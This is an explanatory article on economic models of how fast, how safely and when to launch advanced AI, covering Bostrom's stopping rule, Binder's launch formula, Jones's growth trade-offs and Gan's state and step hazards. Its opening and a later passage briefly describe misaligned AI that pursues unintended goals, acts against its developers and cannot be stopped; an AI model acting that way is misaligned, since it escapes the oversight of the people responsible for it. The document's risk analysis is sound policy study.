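# How fast, how safely and when to build advanced AI: decision models with continuous choices

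## The decision: from whether to build AI to when, how fast and how safely

Decision models of advanced AI are simple mathematical models of how a society, a government or a company should weigh the benefits of very capable AI against the chance that it causes a catastrophe. Economists and philosophers wrote most of them, and most are recent. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person can. Superintelligence is AI that does such tasks far better than any person. In these models, the catastrophe is usually human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The usual cause is misalignment, which means that the AI pursues goals its developers did not intend and nobody can stop it.

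Public debate tends to present the decision as a binary choice between building advanced AI and not building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for a worldwide ban, because they think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Others reply that the benefits justify going ahead. The decision can instead be treated as a continuous choice, where the decision-maker can pick any value in a range, such as a launch date, a speed of development or the share of spending that goes to safety. Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after some very long delay, so their disagreement with other people is already partly about timing.

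When, how fast and how safely to build AI is now a practical question. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of the companies that build the most capable AI, including several chief scientists and chief executives, asked the US government to support work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the question was how to build AI as well as whether to build it.

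Much of the mathematics comes from earlier economic models of environmental damage that might tip into catastrophe, firms racing for a patent, and how much a society should spend on keeping people alive as it gets richer. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays to technology could be worth it if they made extinction less likely, provided one counts everyone who might ever live. In his 2026 paper, he examines what follows if one counts only people who are already alive.

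### The go/no-go calculation

Bostrom begins with the binary choice of whether to build advanced AI. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of existing people, and measures those interests in years of life.

Without superintelligence, he gives the average living person about 40 more years. That is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With superintelligence, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Somebody who faced that risk forever would live another 1,400 years or so on average, since 1 divided by 0.0007 is about 1,400. Now let x be the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everybody. Launching gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. So launching raises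 life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97.1 percent.

The 97 percent cut-off depends mostly on the assumption of 1,400 years of life. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also calculates cut-offs for the case where superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average remaining life, raising it from 40 years to 60. The cut-off then drops to 33.3 percent, or to 66.7 percent if life after the launch is also twice as good as life now. Someone who doubts that AI will defeat aging therefore has no reason to accept the 97 percent figure, whatever they think about the danger.

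The 97 percent figure is a break-even point, not a recommendation. At that level of risk, a person who launches trades a fairly ordinary remaining life for a 3 percent chance of an enormously long one. The two options come out equal only because the calculation counts expected years of life and nothing else. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

The larger problem for anyone who wants advice is that the calculation leaves out the option of waiting, which can matter a great deal. Suppose the risk of universal death today is 50 percent. Launching now easily passes the go/no-go test, with 700 expected years of remaining life against 40 for never launching. But suppose also that safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, so that a launch one year from now would carry a risk of 45 percent. Waiting that year would raise expected remaining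 life from 700 years to about 752, even though about 2.5 percent of people would die in the meantime on Bostrom's mortality figures.

The model also leaves out learning. Developers who wait can test their systems and find out whether the risk is 5 percent or 50 percent. Once tests exist, the best plan is a rule, rather than a fixed date, for deciding whether to launch or keep working given the test results so far. Bostrom builds a model of this kind later in the same paper.

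In practice, x depends on how much money, talent and computing power developers put into safety, but the go/no-go calculation treats it as fixed.

Finally, the calculation leaves out competition between developers. Bostrom concedes that he writes "as if the world had a knob for different dates", although nobody has full control over the timing. A company that wants to wait two years may have a competitor that goes ahead anyway.

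### What the decision-maker can vary

Researchers have put some of these missing pieces back by letting different quantities vary. There are six main ones.

- The launch date. In Bostrom's timing models the decision-maker can launch today, on any later date, or never.
- The length of a pause. Bostrom separates the time until AGI becomes possible from any deliberate delay between that moment and its release. The delay could last weeks or decades.
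- The speed of development. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms each choose a speed anywhere from zero (pausing) to one (racing flat out), and each firm can change its speed at any time.
- The rate of adoption. A society can invent a technology and still bring it into use slowly. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that delay can be the best policy when some of the harm from a new technology is hard to reverse.
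- The share of resources that goes to safety. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides its compute (chips, data centers and the electricity to run them) among customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. For a whole economy the equivalent is a share of national income. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations count for nothing.
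- The risk allowed. A regulator could cap the danger that a company may create and let the schedule adjust. One proposal that Gan studies, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would limit each company to a fixed amount of existential risk per month, for example 1 percent.

A decision-maker usually cannot set all six freely. In Bostrom's basic timing model, risk falls over time on a known schedule, so choosing the launch date also determines the risk at launch. If a regulator instead caps the risk, the completion date depends on the cap, and the regulator does not know that date in advance.

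### Concepts that the models share

Most of the models describe danger with a hazard rate, which is the chance per month or per year that a catastrophe strikes, given that none has struck yet. Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because a catastrophe in March can only strike a world that got through January and February. Even this small monthly hazard, if it continues for ten years, raises the probability of catastrophe to about 70 percent.

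Ordinary death can be modelled the same way, as a constant hazard. Bostrom's 40 remaining years of life correspond to a hazard of 1/40, or 0.025, a year, and his 1,400 years to 1/1,400 a year.

The discount rate is the yearly rate at which later benefits lose weight compared with earlier ones. Bostrom uses it to mean pure impatience, which is caring less about a benefit simply because it comes later. He leaves out the chance of dying before the benefit arrives because the hazard rate already includes it. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), a summary of Jones's 2023 paper for non-economists, mentions rates of 2 to 4 percent. At 3 percent, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a year of life today.

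With Bostrom's formula for discounting at 3 percent, the 1,400-year life expectancy is worth about 33 undiscounted years and the 40-year one about 18, so the highest risk at which launching beats never launching falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent. The 97 percent figure therefore depends heavily on giving a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. But a higher discount rate can also bring the best launch date forward if life after a successful launch would be much better than life now, because impatient people want that better life sooner.

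Curvature of utility measures how quickly extra consumption, or extra years of life, lose value as a person has more of them. It is separate from discounting, which depends on when they come. Bostrom illustrates curvature with a coin flip in which heads doubles your remaining lifespan and tails kills you at once. Someone who valued every year equally would be indifferent to this bet. Few people would take it, which suggests that most of us value the added years less than the ones we already expect to live.

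Jones shows that how long to run a dangerous AI can depend heavily on how much people value getting richer. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. With logarithmic utility, which has a curvature of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The best plan is then to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people about 55 times richer if they survive but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the curvature is 2, well-being cannot rise above a fixed ceiling, however rich people become. The best plan is then to stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a total extinction risk of 4 percent. Jones describes his yearly risk figures as "completely made up", so neither plan is a forecast. But the technology and the danger are identical in both cases, so the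 gap between the plans comes entirely from people's attitude to getting richer.

Jones and Bostrom both write as though one decision-maker chose on behalf of everyone. Economists call this imaginary figure a planner and use it to find the best policy before asking who could carry it out. When laboratories compete, there are several decision-makers, and each looks after its own interests. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much this shortens what Gan calls the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, but they would take 69 months if one common rule governed how much of their compute goes to research on stronger models. The technology is the same in both cases. The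 competing laboratories move faster because each gains from arriving early and bears only part of the danger that its speed creates.

Gan fitted the model to the 18 months, which come from an AI Futures Project scenario, and to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, so any errors in those judgments carry over to the 69 months. The 69 months are also not exactly what a planner would choose, because the common rule maximizes the laboratories' joint payoff and leaves out the benefits to consumers and the losses a catastrophe would bring to everyone else.

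The best choice in any of these models can lie inside the permitted range or at one end of it. At an interior solution, two pressures balance, so waiting slightly longer would do as much harm as good. A corner solution is a best choice at one end of the range (never, at once, full speed, full stop), even though values in between were available. Jones's model produces both. With logarithmic utility and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, the best plan is to run the AI for 40 years, which is an interior solution. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the best plan is not to run the AI at all.

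Corner solutions can look like answers to the binary question of whether to build AI, but they hold only for the model's particular inputs. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends never launching superintelligence if there is no discounting, a 99 percent risk of universal death and no safety progress. If safety research can lower that risk by even a tenth of a percent a year, the best policy is to wait 58 years.

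## When to launch: weighing the cost of delay against safer AI

Delaying the launch of advanced AI gives safety researchers more time and makes the launch less risky, but people meanwhile remain exposed to everything else that might kill them. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which Bostrom lists among earlier work on this trade-off, presents a minimalist model in which the only aim is that humanity survives and ends up with an aligned superintelligence.

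### Binder's model

Binder assumes that humanity faces a background hazard h, the yearly chance of extinction from causes such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics. This is a state risk, which accrues with time spent at a given level of technology. Launching a superintelligence is a step risk (Binder calls it a transition risk), which comes from the advance itself. In the model, an aligned superintelligence permanently ends the background hazard, and a misaligned one kills everyone.

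Let p be the probability that a launch today would be fatal, so that it succeeds with probability 1 − p. Waiting another year reduces the chance that humanity survives long enough to launch by a fraction h, but it also lowers p. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the success probability grows by a larger percentage than h, and the best launch date is when the two rates are equal. For example, if another year would raise the chance of success from 80 percent to 82, a gain of 2.5 percent, it is worth waiting unless the background risk of extinction is above roughly 2.5 percent a year.

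Suppose that p falls at a constant proportional rate r. The success probability then rises by r × p a year, and the two rates are equal when r × p / (1 − p) = h. Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p* = h / (h + r).

In Binder's example, the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, which makes the continuous rate r about 0.105. Humanity should then launch once the risk is a little under 1 percent. If the risk started at 50 percent, it would take about 38 years to fall that far.

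If the background hazard never fades, launching is always the right choice at some point, however dangerous it is. A constant hazard would eventually kill everyone, so even a launch with poor odds is better than waiting forever.

The formula also shows why some decision-makers would launch too early. A government that thinks it has a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war might use that figure for h, which would make its p* nearly 9 percent. Binder concludes that publishing a new safety technique may therefore make extinction more likely. If the technique cuts the launch risk from 12 percent to 5 percent, the government launches when it would otherwise have waited, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk is under 1 percent.

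### Bostrom's model, step by step

Bostrom keeps this structure but counts a different cost of delay. People alive today will die of ordinary causes if they wait long enough, whether or not humanity survives. He compares them to a heart patient who could put off a risky operation until a more skillful surgeon is available, but might die of the disease first.

The model has these ingredients:

- m0 is the yearly hazard of death before the launch, and m1 is the much lower hazard after a successful one.
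- p is the probability that a launch now would kill everybody. It starts at p0 and falls at the rate r as safety research advances.
- ρ (rho) is the discount rate.
- q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life before and after the launch.

Death and impatience each reduce the value of the future at a constant rate, so the two rates add. The total rate is a = m0 + ρ before the launch and b = m1 + ρ after it. A person alive after a successful launch can expect a future worth q1/b. With no discounting and q1 = 1, this is the 1,400 years from the go/no-go calculation.

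Launching now is worth (1 − p) × q1/b. Waiting has one cost and two benefits, each measured per year:

- People lose a fraction a of the value of launching, because some of them die first and the rest get the benefits later. This costs a × (1 − p) × q1/b.
- The launch gets safer, which gains r × p × q1/b.
- People live ordinary life in the meantime, which is worth q0.

At the best moment to launch, the cost equals the sum of the benefits:

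a(1 − p) × q1/b = rp × q1/b + q0.

Multiplying through by b/q1 and collecting the terms in p gives the stopping rule. Launch as soon as p has fallen to

p* = (a − (q0/q1) × b) / (a + r).

If today's risk p0 is already at or below p*, launch at once. Otherwise the wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln(p0/p*).

Binder's rule is a limiting case. If life after the launch is so much better than life before it that q0/q1 approaches zero, p* approaches a/(a + r). This is Binder's formula with ordinary death and impatience in place of extinction.

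### A worked example

Take m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400, no discounting, equal quality of life before and after, and safety research that cuts the risk by 10 percent a year. Then

p* = (0.025 − 0.0007) / (0.025 + 0.105) = 18.6 percent.

The best wait is 8 months if the starting risk is 20 percent and 9.4 years if it is 50 percent. Bostrom gives the same figures in his main results table.

For example, when the risk starts at 50 percent, delaying the launch by a year initially loses about 17.5 expected years of life. It gains about 74 expected years from improved safety, plus the year of ordinary life, so waiting is clearly right. Once the risk has fallen to 10 percent, another year's delay would lose 31.5 expected years and gain fewer than 16. The loss and gain are equal when the risk is 18.6 percent.

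Launching at 18.6 percent risk has slightly worse odds than Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. Bostrom rejects that comparison because the people in his model will die anyway if they don't launch. Starting from the same 50 percent risk, with safety improving at the same speed, Binder's planner waits 38 years and Bostrom's waits 9.4. The whole gap comes from what counts as the harm of delay. Binder uses a 0.1 percent yearly chance that humanity ends, while Bostrom uses a 2.5 percent yearly chance that any given person dies.

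Adding a 3 percent discount rate lowers p* to 15.1 percent and lengthens the wait in the 50 percent case to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, p* rises to 24.7 percent and the wait shrinks to 6.7 years.

The table below gives the best waiting times that Bostrom reports for a starting risk of 50 percent. Each results column after the first adds one assumption to the previous column. The last column uses curved utility, which is discussed later.

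| Yearly fall in risk | Years of life only | With 3% discounting | Life also twice as good | Utility also curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Launch at once | Never | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 0.1% | Launch at once | 142 years | Launch at once | 1.9 years |
| 1% | Launch at once | 29 years | Launch at once | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
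| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 99% | 11.9 months | 11.9 months | 10.6 months | 11.3 months |

The other assumptions hardly affect the best launch date if safety improves by half or more each year, but they determine it almost entirely if safety improves by 1 percent a year or less.

One figure for the undiscounted case looks like a misprint. For a starting risk of 95 percent and 1 percent yearly progress, an online version of the paper gives a wait of 14.3 years, the same wait it gives for a starting risk of 80 percent. The formula gives 31.4 years, and a reader who programmed the model independently got the same answer.

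### What the formula explains

When r is zero, the stopping rule reduces to the go/no-go calculation. The threshold becomes 1 − (q0/q1) × (b/a), which is 97 percent, or 44 percent with discounting at 3 percent. If the risk is above this threshold, it is best never to launch, because waiting would not make the launch safer.

If r is above zero and a successful launch is worth more than continuing ordinary life, "never" cannot be the best choice, because the risk keeps falling and must eventually reach p*. This argument against a permanent ban depends on the generous assumption that steady proportional progress can push the risk as close to zero as anyone likes. If no research can remove some of the danger, the risk levels off at a floor. If that floor is above the go/no-go threshold, "never" is again the best choice, however fast safety improved on the way down. With 3 percent discounting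 and equal quality of life, a floor of 50 percent would be high enough.

Some of the finite waits are also so long that they amount to "never" for almost everybody the model counts. With a 3 percent discount rate, a starting risk of 99 percent and progress of 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is 825 years. By the model's mortality figures, about nine of the people alive today would live to benefit.

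Very fast and very slow safety progress both favor an early launch. Fast progress means the safety work is soon done, while slow progress means another year of waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths during that year. With a starting risk of 50 percent and no discounting, launching at once is best if the risk falls by less than about 2.3 percent a year. The longest optimal wait is about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7 or 8 percent a year. Two people who both recommend a launch within two years might therefore have opposite views of how well safety research is going.

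The stopping rule does not contain p0, the risk of launching today, so p0 affects how long to wait but not how much risk to accept at launch. That depends on how fast safety is improving. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, a planner who counts only years of life should launch when it reaches 18.6 percent, whether it started at 50 percent or 99 percent. If the risk falls by half each year, the same planner should wait until it reaches 3.4 percent. Faster safety progress therefore lowers the risk the planner should accept, even when it brings the launch date forward.

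The quality of life after the launch has a limited effect on how long to wait. Without discounting, making that life twice as good shortens the wait in the 50 percent case only from 9.4 years to 9.2, because 1,400 years of life were already far better than 40. With a 3 percent discount rate, doubling the quality has a larger effect, but further improvements soon make little difference. A life ten times as good brings the wait down to 4.1 years, and an infinitely good one would still leave a wait of about 3.6 years, because people would also have more to lose if the launch went wrong.

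The stopping rule also shows how good life after the launch must be for impatience to hasten the launch instead of delaying it. A higher discount rate brings the launch forward when

q1/q0 > 1 + (m0 − m1)/r.

A higher discount rate shortens the wait only if life after the launch is sufficiently better than life now. It must be about 23 percent better with 10 percent yearly safety progress, and about 3.4 times as good with 1 percent. Bostrom's results for a life twice as good fit this. Raising the discount rate from 1.5 percent to 5 percent shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7 when the initial risk is 50 percent and yearly progress is 10 percent, but lengthens it from about 22 years to 31 when the initial risk is 80 percent and progress is 1 percent.

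### Curved utility over years of life

Up to here, a 1,400-year life has counted as exactly 35 times as good as a 40-year one. Bostrom relaxes this with a standard utility function,

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ),

where x is the total of a person's remaining years, adjusted for quality and discounted, and γ (gamma) is the curvature. With γ = 0 every year counts the same, and with a higher γ the later ones count for less. Health economists have estimated curves of this kind from people's choices about length of life. Bostrom takes values of γ between 0.15 and 0.35 from that work, with 0.26 as his main case.

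He keeps the 3 percent discount rate and the doubled quality of life. In the main case, the optimal wait rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years for a starting risk of 50 percent with 10 percent yearly progress, and from zero to 1.1 years for a starting risk of 20 percent. The highest curvature he tries, 0.35, gives a wait of 9 years in the 50 percent case. A differently shaped curve, calibrated to be comparable with the main one, gives 7.4 years.

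Curvature also modestly lowers the risk that the planner accepts at launch, from 24.7 percent to 20.6 percent in the 50 percent case. The speed of safety progress still matters far more. The planner launches at a risk of about 4 percent if the risk falls by half each year, and at 1.3 percent if it falls by 90 percent a year.

In this version, curvature gives people a reason to wait that has nothing to do with safety. Someone who launches today and dies gets no more years of life, and the curve puts a very high value on the first few, so it is better to live a little longer before taking the risk. For a 50 percent risk that never falls, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of about 1.7 years. His table lists an immediate launch in that case, perhaps because the calculation for zero progress compared only launching now with never launching.

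This creates a problem if the planner recalculates later. A planner who starts at 50 percent risk intends to launch when the risk falls to 20.6 percent, but one who starts at 20 percent waits another 1.1 years, until the risk is 17.9 percent. So a planner who reached the planned date and recalculated from scratch would postpone the launch. With no safety progress, they would postpone it forever. The planner can avoid this by still counting the years already lived since the first calculation.

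The versions of Bostrom's models without curvature do not postpone the launch endlessly in this way, although one reader of his paper worried that all his models would. In these versions, p* stays fixed while the risk falls, so a 9.4-year wait becomes an 8.4-year wait after one year.

### How much does the exact date matter?

Missing the best launch date by about five years makes little difference if one counts only expected years of life. In the undiscounted 50 percent case, launching after 9.4 years, the best date, gives about 910 expected years, while launching after either 5 or 15 years gives about 875. Launching at once gives only 700.

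Of those two plans, launching after 5 years has a 30 percent chance of killing everyone, and launching after 15 years has a 10 percent chance. On the model's mortality figures, about 12 percent of today's population would die before the earlier launch and 31 percent before the later one. The plans come out equally good because the calculation adds up years of life and gives no extra weight to humanity's survival. Someone who gave survival any extra weight would choose the later date.

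The reader who spotted the misprint found the same thing at a lower starting risk. When that risk is 20 percent and progress is 10 percent a year, waiting about 11 years instead of 8 months would cut the risk at launch from 18.6 percent to about 6 percent and reduce people's life expectancy by only a tenth.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Some of the results support an immediate launch. But for someone who thinks the risk is 50 percent and falling by a tenth each year, the model's best launch date is roughly seven to eleven years away, depending on the other assumptions, and waiting several more years would lose little. In a reply to readers, Bostrom advises against focusing too much on the exact numbers, which he means as illustrations of a general pattern.

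### Testing the assumptions

The least realistic number in the worked example may be the death rate. The model assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5 percent, dies each year, which does not follow from an average of 40 remaining years. Bostrom puts current deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8 percent of the world's population. The model gets the average remaining lifespan right but puts far too many of the deaths in the first few years, which are the years that matter for a short delay.

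Correcting the death rate to 0.76 percent in the undiscounted example lowers p* from 18.6 percent to about 6 percent and raises the best wait for a 50 percent starting risk from 9.4 years to about 20. The right answer is somewhere in between, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, but it would have to triple to reach the model's figure. A more realistic pattern of deaths would therefore favor noticeably longer waits than the model does, even for a planner who cares only about people who already exist.

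Better medicine would also favor a longer wait. If ordinary progress doubled average remaining life to 80 years without help from superintelligence, the model's formula would give a wait of about 15 years in the 50 percent case. Some readers complained that Bostrom had not estimated how likely such progress is. He replied that advances in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline.

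The model also assumes a single launch, before which nobody benefits and after which everybody faces the full danger. Bostrom accepts that superintelligence may instead arrive through many gradual advances and deployments, but expects the main considerations to carry over. The basic trade-off probably does, but the formula is harder to apply, because a society that deploys AI gradually has already taken some of the risk and received some of the medical benefits before each later decision. It faces many smaller choices, each with its own values of p and m0.

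Another assumption is that r is constant and the planner knows it. If the planner overestimates r, waiting can be worse than launching immediately. Suppose the planner expects the risk to fall by 10 percent a year and commits to launching in 9.4 years, but the risk actually falls by only 1 percent a year. At launch it is still above 45 percent, and the plan gives about 612 expected years of life, compared with 700 from launching immediately. A planner who could see the slow progress would change course, but it is hard to see how anyone would measure the yearly fall in the probability of an event that has never happened and can happen only once. Bostrom's later models let the rate of progress vary between stages of development.

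The basic model also contains no warning signs. The risk follows a fixed schedule, so the planner learns nothing from a near miss or from a long run of good behavior by weaker systems. Someone who received such evidence could still use the stopping rule if they had a reliable way to update p. Bostrom's later model with safety tests drops the assumption of a fixed schedule.

Finally, this analysis includes only one decision-maker. If there were several, the one with the highest p* would be willing to launch first, and so would determine the launch date. Binder's anxious government would then set the date for everyone else, launching at nearly 9 percent even though humanity would do better to wait for 1 percent.

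## Does slower development mean less risk?

In Binder's and Bostrom's timing models, all the danger of superintelligence comes from a single launch, and waiting makes that launch safer. If AI instead advances through a series of increasingly capable systems, part of the danger comes from systems already in use, and slower progress means people are exposed to that danger for longer.

Binder's model uses the distinction between state risk and step risk from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). State risk builds up with time. For example, if nobody can deflect asteroids, one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk comes from making an advance and doesn't depend on how long the advance takes.

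Gan explains that both kinds of risk arise in AI development. Using a model is a state risk, because the longer it is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows is a step risk.

Bostrom thought the state risk of staying in a world without advanced AI was low compared with the step risk of AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of his book. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) agrees that another year of delay might reduce total risk, but advises against delays of centuries. Its reasoning resembles Binder's, with the background danger coming mainly from other new technologies, such as self-replicating nanotechnology.

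### Adding up the danger

Gan's accounting identity splits the cumulative hazard of a development path into a state part and a step part. Let F be capability, which runs from 0 at the start of the path to 1 at the end. Let h(F) be the state hazard per month at capability F, k(F) the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and t′(F) the number of months spent per unit of capability. Without any safety research,

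H = ∫ h(F) × t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF.

The state part multiplies the hazard at each level of capability by the time spent there. The step part does not depend on time. Slower development therefore raises the state part and leaves the step part unchanged.

In an example with invented numbers, a laboratory needs two years to get from today's AI to superintelligence. The state hazard is 0.05 a year throughout, and the steps have a combined hazard of 0.30.

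- **Two-year path.** The state part is 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 and the step part is 0.30. They add up to 0.40, which gives a 33 percent chance of catastrophe.
- **Four-year path.** The state part doubles to 0.20 and the step part is still 0.30. They add up to 0.50, which gives a 39 percent chance.

The slower path is more dangerous because nothing gets safer during the extra two years. The example, like Gan's main model, includes only the danger up to the end of the path.

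Now suppose that safety research lowers every hazard by the same fraction each year, however fast the laboratory develops AI. If the path lasts T years and research lowers the hazard at a continuous rate σ (sigma), the cumulative hazard becomes

H = (0.05 × T + 0.30) × (1 − e^(−σT)) / (σT).

The last factor is the average share of the original hazard that remains over the whole path.

| Yearly fall in hazard | Chance of catastrophe, two-year path | Chance of catastrophe, four-year path |
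|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 39.3% |
| 10% | 30.3% | 33.5% |
| 22.5% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| 40% | 22.2% | 19.2% |

The slower path is safer here if research removes more than about 22.5 percent of the hazard each year. This break-even point depends on the mix of dangers. Any useful safety research would make the slower path safer if all the danger came from steps. If it all came from a constant state hazard, the slower path would always be riskier, because research would never reduce the danger enough to make up for the extra years of exposure.

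Gan proves a related result, that a permanent limit on the share of compute that goes to research on stronger models raises the total hazard if safety research achieves little or nothing. In Gan's scenario, one such limit lengthens development from 18 months to 30 and adds 5.4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe when safety research is useless.

The extra time also has to produce safety knowledge that faster development would not. If researchers could learn about safety only by studying stronger models, safety would depend on capability instead of time, and a slower laboratory would know no more at each level of capability than a faster one.

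In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed whatever developers do, and the danger depends on how far the most capable AI is above it. Slower development then means less danger at every date. But a pause does not end the danger at once, because existing systems remain above the threshold until it rises to their level.

### Safety as something richer societies buy

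Over longer periods, technology also makes people richer, and richer people pay more for safety. Charles Jones developed this idea in *Life and Growth* (2016). *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes his model as one in which inventors can work on either ordinary or safety technology. As consumption grows, people value extra consumption less and staying alive more. If the value of extra consumption falls fast enough, society moves much of its effort from consumption to safety.

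*Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) used a similar choice between kinds of technology, but let a larger economy create more danger each year. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the formula, in which the hazard rises with a power of consumption and falls with a power of the amount of safety goods. With moderate parameters, the hazard first rises and then falls as society gets richer. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have used it for pollution, which can rise in a poor country and fall once the country can afford to clean up.

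Aschenbrenner concluded that humanity may be in a "time of perils", with enough technology to destroy itself but not yet enough wealth to be willing to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth would raise the yearly risk at first but shorten the dangerous period. Aschenbrenner also found that eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger grows strongly with the size of the economy and research has sharply diminishing returns.

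### Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model

The economist Philip Trammell later rebuilt the argument with Aschenbrenner in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They begin with a world that has no safety policy, where the hazard depends only on the level of technology. The total danger is then the state part of Gan's sum, but over the whole future instead of a single development period.

Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level of technology. If the total hazard is finite, acceleration lowers it. If the total is infinite, catastrophe is certain eventually, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that. Permanently faster growth can make an infinite total finite, while permanent stagnation makes the total infinite because the yearly hazard stays fixed above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returned the world to its 1924 condition. The yearly hazard may have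 been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

None of this gives any reason to expect that later technology will be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who chooses x, the fraction of possible consumption that society actually enjoys. Society gives up the rest for safety, either by spending it on things like pandemic detection or by banning dangerous ways of producing goods. If A is the level of technology, consumption is A × x and the hazard is

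δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1.

Here δ̄ is a constant, α (alpha) measures how strongly better technology raises the hazard when x stays the same, and β (beta) measures how strongly sacrifice lowers it. In the paper's simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard, while halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society whose technology had doubled could therefore halve x, consume as much as before and face half the old hazard. The condition β > α guarantees this option. Without this condition, no society could avoid catastrophe unless its consumption fell to zero.

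The planner chooses x at every date to maximize discounted utility, weighted by the chance that civilization still exists. Early on, extra consumption is worth a lot compared with the future, so the planner keeps x at 1 and the hazard rises with technology. Later it becomes worthwhile to give up more and more consumption.

Whether the hazard then falls fast enough depends on γ, the curvature of utility:

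- If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. A proportional rise in consumption is worth less and less, while survival keeps its value, so the planner drives the hazard toward zero quickly enough for long-term survival to be possible.
- If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. This is too slow, because the total still grows without limit.
- If γ is below 1, the hazard levels off above zero and catastrophe is certain eventually. Acceleration cannot make it any more certain, but it can bring it forward.

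In the paper's calibration, where γ is 1.5, a year of life today is worth about four times a person's yearly consumption. If consumption doubled, a year of life would be worth about six and a half times the new level. Because the value of a year of life rises faster than consumption, the society devotes a growing share of what it can produce to safety.

Their simulation starts in 1949 and sets today's risk of a man-made existential catastrophe at 0.1 percent a year. The risk rises for about another 25 years and then declines, leaving humanity with about a 65 percent chance of avoiding such a catastrophe forever. If technology jumped ten years ahead today, society would skip the risk of those ten years, and its chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

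With the paper's parameters, the same jump would raise the chance of catastrophe within the next 25 years from about 3.4 percent to about 4 percent, because society would reach the most dangerous years sooner. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could therefore accept the model and still prefer not to accelerate. In an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader asked why its graphs covered hundreds of years when debates about AI risk usually look 20 to 100 years ahead.

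### When the danger comes from progress itself

The results so far concern state risk. To include step risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on the speed of progress, Ȧ, as well as its level:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × Ȧ^ζ × x^β.

The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly speed raises the yearly hazard. If progress doubles in speed while policy stays fixed, ζ = 1 means that the yearly hazard doubles but lasts half as long, so the total hazard stays the same. Gan's step part and Jones's models both assume ζ = 1. If ζ is 2, the yearly hazard quadruples and the total doubles. If ζ is 0.5, the total falls by about 30 percent.

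The table gives the full conditions. The last two rows describe brief accelerations, and the last one assumes that γ is above 1.

| Source of danger | Acceleration lowers total risk | No change | Acceleration raises total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| State risk, no policy | Total hazard is finite | Total hazard is infinite and the acceleration is temporary | Never |
| State risk, best policy | γ > 1 | γ ≤ 1 | Never |
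| Step risk, x held fixed | ζ < 1 | ζ = 1 | ζ > 1 |
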